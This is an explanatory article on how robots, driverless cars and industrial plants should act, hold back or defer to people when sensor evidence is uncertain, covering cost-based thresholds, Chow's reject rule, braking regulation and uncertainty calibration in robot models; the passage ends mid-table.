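# Acting on uncertain sensor signals: when a machine should act, hold back or ask a person

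## From a sensor reading to a physical action

Robots, driverless cars, aircraft control systems and automated industrial plants turn sensor readings into physical actions. A car brakes in response to a camera image, or a plant closes a valve in response to a pressure reading. The readings are often somewhat wrong, and the machine usually has to decide what to do before anyone can find out how wrong they are. Engineers therefore need rules for when the evidence is good enough to act on and what the machine should do when it isn't.

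Doing nothing can cause harm, but a physical action is often hard to undo. A program that makes a mistake on a website can often return to a saved state, though some transactions are final. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that compares software agents with robots, points out that a failed physical action may have shifted objects, changed materials and used up supplies without leaving a complete record. The robot then has to work out the state of its surroundings before it can plan a recovery.

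Two weeks after a November 2024 fire at a German chemical plant, a highly explosive, shock-sensitive gas was found in a damaged reactor. Making the reactor safe meant opening a valve beside it to let in an inert gas. Turning the valve could set off an explosion if sensitive condensate had formed inside, but leaving it shut would leave the explosive gas in place. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a task force opened the valve with a remote-controlled robot from more than 200 metres away. A member of the plant's crisis team confirmed that the operators had found the right reactor and helped them pick the right valve. Afterwards, a drone outside the building filmed a flowmeter, which showed that the inert gas was flowing. People made all the important decisions that day, some of which an autonomous robot would have had to make itself from the same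 dim camera images the operators had.

### The valve robot

A much simpler, invented case makes the calculation easier. An inspection robot with a gas detector patrols a plant and can close a valve on the gas line it is inspecting. On one round, the detector signals a leak.

The robot has only its readings to judge whether there is a leak. If the leak is real, closing the valve cuts off the gas early, while leaving it open lets gas collect and possibly ignite. If there is no leak, closing the valve loses production and people have to restart part of the process. The robot can also delay the choice by driving closer for a second reading or asking an operator in the control room, but a real leak continues in the meantime.

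This machine's inspection abilities exist in a real robot, but its authority to close a valve is invented for this example. *A Smart Robotic System for Industrial Plant Supervision* (Gómez-Rosal, Bergau and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that finds its own way around a plant, detects methane leaks and estimates their flow rate. Many real plants also have fixed gas detectors with their own shutdown system, which the example leaves out so that everything depends on the robot.

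### The chain, step by step

Five steps lie between the leak and the closed valve.

1. The **sensor** turns a physical quantity into a signal. The robot's detector does not measure "a leak". It measures how much gas there is in the air at one spot.
2. The **estimate** turns signals into a claim about the world, such as "gas is escaping from this pipe joint". This step involves inference, because a draught can thin the gas out and a harmless source nearby can raise the reading.
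3. The **decision** picks an action that suits the estimate and the machine's task: close the valve.
4. The **gate** is a rule that lets the physical action go ahead only if the evidence for it meets a set condition.
5. The **actuator** (a motor, a brake, a valve) carries the action out.

Process plants have used a compact version of this chain for a long time. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a university course text, divides an automatic safety system into initiators such as detectors, a logic solver, and final elements such as valves. In one of her examples a transmitter measures the pressure in a tank, and the logic solver compares the reading with a fixed value, the "high high" setpoint. If the pressure exceeds the setpoint, the logic solver sends a command that closes a shutdown valve. Estimate, decision and gate shrink here to one comparison:

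close the valve if *p* > *p*<sub>HH</sub>

where *p* is the measured pressure and *p*<sub>HH</sub> the setpoint. A lower "high" setpoint only raises an alarm. So even this simple system asks for less evidence before it alerts a person than before it acts.

A robot's gate can have the same form but use the strength of the evidence, *s*, such as the estimated probability of a leak. If *τ* is the threshold for a given action, the robot may take that action only if *s* ≥ *τ*. The difficulty is that *s* comes from a long calculation, often inside a neural network, whereas a pressure reading comes almost directly from an instrument.

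Chen and colleagues describe the robot's work as a loop of five functions: perceive, anticipate, plan, act and verify. This adds to the chain a forecast of what the action will do and a check afterwards on what it did. They count an action as feasible only if the robot can reach the target without a collision, its motors can make the movement, the action stays within safety limits, and there is time for it. These tests are necessary, but they all rely on the robot's current estimate of the world. A valve robot that is wrong about the leak can pass every one of them and shut down a healthy plant, so the evidence for the leak needs a separate test.

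Researchers have done little work on the check after an action. Chen and colleagues reviewed 64 benchmarks (standard tests for robots and software agents) and found that 55 explicitly score the action, while only 3 explicitly score whether the agent can tell success from failure. Some of the others test this indirectly, through the overall result. If an action can't be reversed, a check afterwards comes too late to prevent the harm, so the gate before the action matters more.

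### Noisy, conflicting and unverified readings

Evidence can be weak in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A **noisy** reading contains random error. A bathroom scale, for example, may show slightly different weights when the same person steps on it several times. The errors scatter around the true value, so if they are independent of each other, averaging four readings halves the typical error. A valve robot in a gusty yard gets noisy readings, but if the leak is steady, it can often solve the problem by staying in place and taking more of them.

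Readings **conflict** when two sources disagree by more than their usual error. Suppose a kitchen clock shows 8:10 and a phone shows 8:00. Averaging them gives 8:05, which is probably wrong whichever device is right. It helps to have a reason to trust one source over the other, such as knowing that the phone sets its time over the network and that the clock's battery is old. The same problem arises in a driverless car when the radar receives an echo from a stretch of road that looks empty in the camera image.

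A reading is **unverified** when nothing confirms where it came from or how old it is. An unsigned, undated note on the fridge saying the dog has had its dinner is unverified. It may be legible and agree with everything else in the kitchen but still be yesterday's, and rereading it won't show which day it was written. A gas detector stuck at its last value produces the same kind of evidence, as does a robot's stored map that shows a valve open because it was open an hour ago.

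Unverified readings are probably the easiest to overlook. Noisy readings scatter and conflicting ones disagree, but a stale reading can look better than a live one because it doesn't change. Chen and colleagues note that a robot that remembers everything accumulates outdated and contradictory information, while one that forgets quickly has to keep rediscovering its surroundings.

All of this can be lost before the estimate reaches the gate. If the gate receives only "leak: yes", it cannot distinguish a fresh reading from an old one. Chen and colleagues propose a "qualified belief", an estimate that carries its confidence, source, freshness and the conditions under which the robot obtained it. They offer these fields as criteria for analysing robots and do not claim that all existing robots record them. A gate that receives only the confidence figure can handle noise, but it will accept readings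 from a frozen detector.

### Two ways to be wrong

A **false trigger** occurs when the machine acts although the condition that would justify acting is absent, as when the valve robot closes the valve and there is no leak. Industry has many names for this error, and Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, list "spurious trip", "nuisance trip", "false activation" and "premature closure" among others. A **missed trigger** occurs when the condition is present but the machine does not act. The cause can be anywhere in the chain, such as a blocked detector, a gate that requires too much evidence or a valve that sticks.

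If the sensors and the estimate stay fixed, the designer can only trade one error for the other. A higher threshold *τ* generally causes fewer false triggers and more missed triggers. Reducing both takes better evidence, which usually requires more time, equipment or human attention.

Lundteigen and Rausand also point out that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, mentions spurious activation in its definition of a "safe failure". That wording makes sense for equipment whose safety function is to shut something down, since an unnecessary shutdown leaves the process at rest, but it is a poor guide to machines in general.

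### The options short of full action

A machine with weak evidence has more than two choices. For the valve robot they look roughly like this:

| Option | What the valve robot does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Closes the valve at once | There was no leak, and the plant stops for nothing |
| Act in a reduced way | Throttles the flow without cutting it off | A real leak continues, only more slowly |
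| Look again | Drives closer and takes another reading | The detour takes time and may carry the robot into the gas |
| Wait | Stays put while more readings come in | Gas collects |
| Stop | Breaks off its round and leaves the valve alone | A real leak continues, and nobody may know of it |
| Ask | Sends its readings to the control room | The answer comes late, or it is wrong |

Researchers have started to build such choices into robots. *When to Make a Decision* (2026) describes a planned design for a mobile robot with an arm, which can explore further, ask the user a question, or carry out the task once its confidence passes a threshold. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) is a benchmark for robots that should decline some requests. Its instructions to the model describe abstaining as "a valid and expected robot behavior" when, for example, the requested object is not in view. This needs to be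 explicit because a test that counts only completed tasks gives a robot no credit for correctly abstaining.

The best option depends on more than the robot's confidence. Chen and colleagues name four other considerations: what resources another observation would take, whether it is likely to resolve the doubt, how reversible the action is, and what follows if the decision is wrong. A slight doubt may be acceptable when the robot can undo the action but unacceptable when it can't. They also warn that asking for help at every dip in confidence defeats the purpose of an autonomous robot.

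Looking again, waiting and asking are all forms of **hold**, in which the machine delays an action to learn more. During a hold, a moving car keeps covering ground, and an arm that has lifted a heavy part must keep supporting it. Every hold therefore needs a **fallback**, which is what the machine physically does while it holds or after it gives up, such as slowing, stopping or pulling over.

Much of the vocabulary for road vehicles comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering standards body SAE International. It uses "fallback" narrowly, for the response to a system failure or to leaving the conditions the system was designed for. Doubt about a single object on the road may be neither, but the car still has to do something while the doubt lasts. The document also defines the **minimal risk condition** as a stable, stopped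 condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Reaching this condition does not guarantee safety. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, the vehicle may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first.

**Deferral** means handing a decision to a person. In driverless vehicles this is often **remote assistance**, in which a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice but does not drive it. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that stops because it detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. If the remote person brakes or steers in real time, SAE International calls it remote driving, which depends far more on a fast and steady connection.

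The bag example contains most of the chain. The sensor correctly detected an object, but the vehicle misidentified it. The vehicle held back and stopped, which was its fallback, and a person supplied the missing judgement. Stopping carried little risk there because the vehicle had time to stop and, presumably, nobody was close behind it.

### Caution has no fixed direction

A machine that acts on an uncertain sensor signal can cause harm, but so can one that holds back. After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that wrong data from a single sensor had made an automatic system push the nose down repeatedly. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its design ruled out automatic emergency braking and relied on an operator who was looking away, according to *Collision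 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents.

A stricter gate would have made the aircraft safer, but the car's gate effectively blocked emergency braking regardless of the evidence. Whether it is safer to open or close a valve also depends on the situation. The robot in the invented plant prevents an explosion by closing a valve, while the crew at the German plant prevented one by opening a valve. The rule "when in doubt, do nothing" therefore assumes that inaction is the less harmful mistake, and a designer has to check that assumption separately for each action the machine can take.

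## How strong the evidence must be: costs, base rates and the option to ask

The threshold *τ* in a gate should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *F* be the cost of a false trigger, *M* the cost of a missed trigger, and *p* the probability that the condition is present. If the valve robot closes the valve, there is a 1 − *p* chance that it does so for nothing, so its expected loss (its average loss over many such cases) is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it leaves the valve open, its expected loss is *pM*. Closing is better when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to:

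close the valve if *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

When both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a missed leak costs five times as much as a needless closure (*F* = 1, *M* = 5), the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 17%. The robot should then sometimes close the valve even when there is probably no leak. Similarly, Elkan (2001) says in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine.

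The unit of cost doesn't matter, because doubling both costs leaves the threshold unchanged. But *F* and *M* must measure how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one, and this is easy to get wrong. Elkan found the error in a published set of German loan data. The cost table listed 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. The valve robot's designer could make a similar mistake. If a stoppage costs 1 and a leak left running costs 6, the designer might set *M* to 6. It should be 5, because closing the valve on a real leak would still have cost 1.

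The harm a mistake does also varies from case to case. On Elkan's illustrative figures, a bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a $10 payment only above about 40%. A driverless car that brakes for nothing does little harm on an empty road but a lot with a lorry close behind. If missing an obstacle does 100 units of harm, and needless braking does 1 unit on the empty road but 25 in front of the lorry, the probability of an obstacle at which the car should brake rises from about 1% to 20%, so no fixed threshold is right for both situations.

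### The probability behind an alarm

The rule uses the probability of a leak given an alarm. A detector's specification is more likely to give the reverse, the probability of an alarm given a leak, and the two can be far apart. Suppose the robot's detector catches 99% of leaks and gives a false alarm on 1% of leak-free readings, and that 1 reading in 1,000 comes from a real leak. This last figure is the base rate. Out of 100,000 readings, the robot would on average get:

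| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real leak | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No leak | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms come from a leak, so after an alarm *p* is about 9%. The detector is right 99% of the time, but leak-free readings are so common that their few errors outnumber the real leaks ten to one. In symbols, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*:

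*p* = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *F* = 1 and *M* = 5, closing the valve after an alarm has an expected loss of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for leaving it open. If these are the only options, the robot should leave the valve open.

The same alarm gives a different *p* in a plant with a different base rate. If 1 reading in 100 comes from a leak, *p* after an alarm is 50%, and closing the valve becomes clearly better than leaving it open. Elkan proves a general formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes, which amounts to multiplying the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. The correction holds only if leaks and clean air produce the same kinds of readings as before. An older plant might have more leaks but also more harmless fumes, and then the designer would have to measure the false-alarm rate again.

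### Asking as a third option

Suppose the robot can also ask an operator. We assume for now that the operator is always right and that a question adds a loss of *A* = 0.2 for the operator's time and the interrupted round. Asking then has an expected loss of 0.20, less than half that of leaving the valve open.

Asking is better than leaving the valve open when *p* > *A*/*M*, and better than closing it when *p* < 1 − *A*/*F*. With these costs, the robot should leave the valve open below 4%, ask between 4% and 80%, and close the valve above 80%. The 17% threshold now falls within the asking range, so it matters only when nobody can answer. If asking cost more than *FM*/(*F* + *M*), here about 0.83, the robot should never ask.

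C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived the general form of this rule for machines that read printed characters on documents such as cheques. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints Chow's two papers on the rule. In the 1957 paper, the machine may reject a character instead of identifying it. Chow assigned a cost to every combination of true character and decision. A misreading costs more than a rejection, and a rejection costs more than a correct reading. The machine calculates the expected cost of each possible answer and of a rejection, then chooses the option with the lowest. The valve robot's three zones are a simple case of this rule, with two possible truths and unequal costs for the two mistakes.

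The 1970 paper treats the simpler case in which all errors cost the same. If *W*<sub>e</sub>, *W*<sub>r</sub> and *W*<sub>c</sub> are the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct reading, the rule is:

reject if the highest probability is below 1 − *t*, where *t* = (*W*<sub>r</sub> − *W*<sub>c</sub>) / (*W*<sub>e</sub> − *W*<sub>c</sub>)

If a misreading costs ten times as much as a manual check and a correct reading costs nothing, *t* is 0.1. The machine should reject any character it can't identify with at least 90% probability. A rejected character could go to "rescan or manual inspection", much as the robot can look again or ask a person. With only two possible answers, the more probable one always has at least a 50% chance, so a *t* above 1/2 never leads to a rejection.

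Chow also proved that *t* is the rate at which rejections remove errors. Around *t* = 0.1, about ten extra rejections prevent one error, and around *t* = 0.01, it takes about a hundred. It is therefore hard to make a robot almost error-free by having it ask more often, because each further mistake prevented takes more questions than the last.

All of this assumes accurate probabilities, which a neural network may not produce. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes separate thresholds for different classes, so the valve robot could use one for "leak" and another for "no leak".

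### An operator who makes mistakes

Real operators are sometimes wrong. Suppose the operator misjudges a fraction *e* of cases, at the same rate whether or not there is a leak, and the robot does as it is told. The expected loss from asking becomes:

*A* + *e*(*pM* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

After one alarm, the expected loss from asking is 0.2 + 1.36*e*, where *e* is the operator's error rate. This reaches 0.45, the loss from leaving the valve open, when *e* is about 18%. Above that rate, the robot does better not to ask. Lower error rates also narrow the range of *p* in which asking is best. At an error rate of 10%, the range is about 6.5% to 50%, compared with 4% to 80% for an infallible operator.

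Even if asking the operator added no loss of its own, it would stop being useful at an operator error rate of about 33%. Because nine in ten alarms are false, an operator who sees leaks that aren't there causes about twice the expected loss of one who overlooks real leaks at the same error rate, even though each overlooked leak causes five times as much loss as each false detection. Designers might therefore want to show the operator evidence that can rule out a leak, such as a camera view of a harmless source of gas.

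### When the answer comes too late

So far the leak has waited politely for the operator. Suppose instead that the gas could ignite, so that a missed leak costs 100, and that a real leak does 20 units of extra harm while the robot waits for an answer. The operator is infallible again. After one alarm, the expected losses are:

| Action | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Close the valve at once | 0.91 × 1 | 0.91 |
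| Leave the valve open | 0.09 × 100 | 9.0 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 0.2 + 0.09 × 20 | 2.0 |

Asking costs the same as before, but holding back until the person answers now costs more, so the robot should close the valve first and ask afterwards. At this probability, asking first is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than about 7.9 to the cost of a real leak.

When the evidence is weaker and *p* is between about 0.25% and 3.8%, asking first is the best of the three options with these costs. A faint reading that falls short of an alarm might be in this range. The more harm a delay does, the less likely a leak must be for the wait to be acceptable, so the robot has to ask earlier.

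The machine can also close the valve first and then ask an operator whether to reopen it. Suppose a quick all-clear reduces the loss for a needless closure from 1 to 0.5. If the operator is infallible, the expected loss is about 0.65, compared with 0.91 for closing without asking. Closing first is also less dangerous than asking first if nobody answers, because the plant stays shut down.

But the operator now has to be much more reliable. If wrongly reopening the valve brings back the full cost of 100, asking afterwards is worthwhile only if the operator is wrong less than about 2.7% of the time. A 10% error rate was low enough for advice on the minor leak but is too high for reopening this valve on a single judgement. The plant could require a second check before reopening, or leave the valve shut until someone has inspected the pipe.

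### What information is worth

An answer or a new reading is valuable only if it can change what the robot does. Before the robot asks about the minor leak, its best option is to leave the valve open, with an expected loss of 0.45. An infallible answer would remove that loss, so information about the leak is worth at most 0.45. Decision theorists call this maximum the value of perfect information.

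The value of imperfect information is the amount by which it reduces expected loss. Suppose the robot drives closer and takes a second reading, with errors independent of the first. Another alarm would raise *p* to about 91%, and the robot would close the valve. If there were no alarm, *p* would fall back to 0.1%, and the robot would leave the valve open. The second reading reduces the expected loss from 0.45 to about 0.014, so it is worth almost as much as the infallible operator. But if a harmless source nearby caused the first alarm, it will probably cause a second one too, and the reading is worth far less.

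By contrast, a measurement that could only move *p* to between 5% and 12% would not help a robot that can't ask anyone. Every value in that range is below its 17% threshold, so the robot would leave the valve open whatever the result. Designers can test any planned check the same way. If every possible result leads to the same action, the check only causes delay.

### Actions that can be undone

Chen and colleagues list reversibility among the considerations that should affect a robot's choice, and under the cost rule its effect can be large. If the robot can undo an action, *F* covers only the harm done before it does so. In the minor leak example, *M* = 5. If operators can reopen the valve within minutes, *F* might be 0.1, and the threshold falls to about 2%. If closing the valve ruins a whole batch of product, *F* might be 20, and the threshold rises to 80%.

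A low *F* can also make asking pointless. With *F* = 0.1, closing the valve after one alarm has an expected loss of 0.09, less than the 0.2 lost by asking. A robot that asks permission for every easily reversed action therefore wastes time and its operators' attention.

A simple estimate of *F* can miss a further drawback of irreversible actions, which is that the robot can't use what it learns later to undo them. The value of that later information is a reason not to act now. Inaction can also become irreversible. A robot that leaves a gas valve open can reverse that choice only until the gas ignites.

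A low threshold for reversible actions makes sense only if somebody notices the mistake. If a valve could be reopened in minutes but would stay shut for a week because nobody checks it, its *F* should be that of a week's closure.

### When nobody knows the numbers

For rare events, a designer may not know the costs or the base rate. A plant that has never had a serious leak has no leaks from which to estimate the rate. Even 3,000 readings without a leak don't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, because at that rate 3,000 independent readings would all be leak-free about one time in twenty. People also disagree about the cost of an explosion, and the formula gives an equally precise threshold for each guess.

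This is a serious objection to trusting any single threshold, but a much weaker one to doing the calculation, because the best action often stays the same over a wide range of inputs. Sensitivity analysis means varying the inputs to find where the decision changes. For the minor leak with an infallible operator, asking after an alarm is best for any base rate between about 1 in 2,400 and 1 in 26. At the original base rate, asking is best whenever *M* is above about 2.2. Asking would therefore still be the right choice if the true leak rate were anywhere from half to 30 times the designer's estimate of 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were a tenth of the estimate, the robot should leave the valve open without asking.

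If there is no operator to ask, the designer has to know whether a missed leak costs more than about ten times as much as a needless closure. If reasonable estimates of that ratio fall on both sides of ten, sensitivity analysis can show what people disagree about but can't settle the disagreement.

A worst-case rule chooses the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. In its crudest form it ignores probability, so a robot without an operator would close the valve after every reading, alarm or not, because a leak is always possible. A more sensible version considers only plausible base rates. If these run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, *p* after an alarm lies between 1% and 50%. The worst expected loss is then 0.99 for closing the valve and 2.5 for leaving it open, so the robot should close it, whereas under the best single guess of 9% it should leave it open. The worst-case rule protects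 against underestimating the leak rate but causes more needless stoppages, which seems reasonable when the danger is an explosion but excessive for small leaks.

A designer can also set a limit on one type of error and reduce the other as far as possible. The limit might be one needless closure per 1,000 leak-free readings. Since leak-free readings are plentiful, the designer can check this limit without waiting for a leak. The detection rate is harder to check. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 1% of leaks, engineers would need to stage about 300 leaks and have it detect every one. Chow proposed a related method in 1957, which fixes the share of rejected characters and then minimises the errors.

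Fixing a limit on needless closures still involves a judgement about costs, because any threshold *τ* on the probability of a leak implies a cost ratio *M*/*F* of (1 − *τ*)/*τ*. If the limit leads to a gate that acts only above 50%, the designer has in effect decided that a missed leak is no worse than a needless stoppage. The ratio is worth calculating before accepting the limit, since few people would agree to that one for an explosive gas.

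### A regulator limits both errors

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, tests cars for both missed triggers and false activations. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued it in May 2024 for new cars and other light vehicles. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph for a collision with a vehicle and 45 mph for one with a pedestrian, and it must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) notes that the standard also includes tests intended to limit false activations.

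Either set of tests would be easy to pass alone. A car that braked for every shadow would do well on the tests for missed triggers, and a car with its emergency braking disabled, like the Uber test car in Tempe, would pass the tests for unnecessary braking. To pass both sets, a manufacturer needs sensors and software that can distinguish situations that require braking from those that don't.

False activations are probably the harder error to limit with tests, because they have so many chances to occur. Suppose a car checks ten times a second whether to brake, and one check in a million independently gives a false alarm. The car would then brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A few test-track runs would almost never reveal this fault. Causes on real roads also vary. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report on the trucking industry's experience, describes drivers' complaints about braking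 set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve. It also mentions 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a travel lane. FMVSS 127 doesn't cover trucks that heavy, but the complaints show how much harm a false activation can do.

The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, considers the standard's 62 mph requirement unrealistic, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. The group's president said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", National Law Review reports. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The agency's November 2024 notice in the Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*,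 made small corrections and rejected the other requests for changes. The trade group went to court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, with smaller ones following a year later. The existing deadlines stand until the agency completes the process, as Jacob points out. NHTSA's stated reason is missed triggers, because current systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). NHTSA is also inviting comments, and SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* suggests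 that the agency might reconsider the mandate if the evidence shows that unexpected braking is a significant danger.

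## How well robot models know when they are unsure

The cost rule works only if *p* is accurate. In the minor leak example, a robot with no operator to ask should close the valve when *p* is above about 17%. If its software estimates *p* at 10% in cases where there is a leak 30% of the time, the robot will leave the valve open when it should close it. Many robots get *p* from neural networks, whose estimates can be far from the actual frequencies.

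### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, an agent that is 80% confident should be right about 80% of the time, as Yu, Shah and colleagues explain in *Uncertainty in Action* (2025), a study of software agents that play Minecraft.

To check this, engineers take cases with known answers, group them by stated confidence and work out how often the model was right in each group. Suppose the valve robot has judged 100 test cases:

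| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against stated confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This robot's points all lie below it, so the robot is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

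ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of cases in group *b* and *N* is the total. For this robot the ECE is 11.5 percentage points. The average can hide the gap that matters most. An engineer who lets the robot act only above 90% would expect about 1 wrong action in 20, but the robot would get 1 in 5 wrong.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful either. The robot was right in 72 of the 100 cases. Had it stated 72% every time, its ECE would have been zero, but a gate using that score could only have let through every case or none. The problem is worse with rare events. If 1 reading in 1,000 comes from a leak, software that always puts the probability of a leak at 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but never detects a leak.

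A gate therefore also needs wrong answers to get lower confidence than right ones, which Yu and colleagues call failure prediction. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success (ties count as half). The robot in the table scores 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. If a model is consistently right 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, an engineer can replace the 95% with 80%. A common method, Platt scaling, uses cases with known outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities. But the curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't help a model whose confidence is as high for wrong answers as for correct ones. The curve can also become inaccurate when conditions change.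 Conformal prediction, which a later section explains, uses past cases to build a set of possible answers instead of correcting a single probability.

### Where an uncertainty score comes from

The easiest source of a confidence estimate is the model's own output. A network that chooses between fixed answers usually gives each one a probability, and a gate can use the highest. But the probabilities cover only those answers, so a network limited to "leak" or "no leak" has to divide 100% between the two even when the camera shows something that wasn't in the training data.

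Engineers can also train several models on the same task and measure how much they disagree. The models tend to agree unless the training data are too thin to settle the answer. Because this method needs at least two models, it takes a lot of compute for large networks. It can also fail without warning. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, note that separately trained models often converge to similar functions, in which case they may agree on a wrong answer.

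A third approach measures how far a new situation is from the training data. Engineers call a situation out-of-distribution if it is unlike that data. Distances between raw camera images are a poor measure of similarity, so the usual method compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its inputs. Similar situations should have embeddings that are close together.

Keller and colleagues apply this to vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Their score for an embedding *z* is:

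*u*(*z*) = *k*(*z*, *z*) − *k*(*z*, *Z*) (*K* + *λI*)<sup>−1</sup> *k*(*Z*, *z*)

Here *Z* stands for the embeddings of the training examples, *k* measures the similarity of two embeddings, *K* holds the similarities among the training examples, and *λ* is a small constant. The first term is always 1, which stands for complete unfamiliarity, and the second subtracts whatever the training examples cover. With a single training example at distance *d*, and leaving out *λ*, the formula becomes:

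*u* = 1 − exp(−*d*² / *ℓ*²)

where *ℓ* sets how quickly similarity fades. The score is 0 at the training example itself, 0.63 at distance *ℓ* and 0.98 at twice that distance.

In tests on SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model, in LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks for robot arms, the score did about as well as disagreement between two models and took up to about 50 times less computing time. Separate scores for the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own position can also show which input is unfamiliar. That might help a robot decide whether to look again, which could resolve an unfamiliar view, or ask a person about an unfamiliar instruction.

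A robot can succeed in unfamiliar situations and fail in familiar ones. A new tablecloth changes the image but may not affect the grasp, and a robot can drop a cup it has picked up a thousand times. Keller and colleagues also found that the usual LIBERO evaluation mainly measures how well a score distinguishes well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones. It is a weak test of how well the score ranks situations within a task, because chance variation between runs obscures the differences. A gate often needs that ranking to decide whether the robot should attempt a particular grasp.

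*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) converts a robot's familiarity with a situation into a probability of success. The method assigns each moment in the successful demonstrations a random string of coin flips, +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the string from the robot's situation. Coin flips have no pattern, so the best prediction for a situation that occurs *n* times is the average of its *n* strings. If a situation occurs once, the network can memorise the string, and the average squared output is 1. If it occurs 100 times, the flips mostly cancel and the average squared output falls to about 1/100. A large output therefore indicates a rare situation.

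The network also takes into account how far the task has progressed, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot should have lifted something. Platt scaling, fitted to successful and failed runs, then turns the score into a probability. The method assumes that, at the same stage of a task, more familiar situations more often end in success. Huang and colleagues report that handing low-confidence runs to an expert raised the success rate compared with never intervening. A sufficiently good expert would raise it even on runs picked at random, so this comparison is weak evidence that the score identifies the runs likely to fail.

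### Why an average hides the moment that matters

Some VLAs do give probabilities for their movements. OpenVLA describes each small movement with seven numbers, six for the motion of the arm's end and one for the gripper, and assigns a probability to each of 256 possible values for every number. The spread of these probabilities is the token entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is 0 if one value has all the probability, 0.69 if two values share it equally and about 5.5 if all 256 are equally likely. It doesn't depend on what the values mean, so an even split between two almost identical movements has the same entropy as an even split between moving left and moving right.

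A robot produces uncertainty estimates many times a second, and engineers have often averaged them over the whole task. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, call this the "Averaging Trap". Suppose that in a run of 300 steps, the entropy is 3 for the 15 steps in which the robot fumbles the grasp and 0.5 for the rest. The average is 0.63, so the run looks less risky than a successful one with a steady entropy of 0.7.

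One remedy is to average over short windows and keep the highest average. With a window of 60 steps, the fumbled run scores 1.13 and the successful one still scores 0.7. Taking the highest single value worked worse than the overall average, because successful runs also contain brief, harmless spikes. Windows of about 50 to 90 steps (2.5 to 4.5 seconds) worked best on the long tasks.

The full method also gives entropy a different weight when the commanded movement reverses direction from one step to the next, since a shaky arm may be about to fail. It learns from past runs how much weight to give each of the seven numbers. The gripper received the maximum weight in all four groups of LIBERO tasks, which makes sense because many failures happen during grasping.

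| LIBERO tasks | Runs in which OpenVLA succeeds | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, full method | Accuracy, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 80% | 0.845 | 0.936 | 94% |
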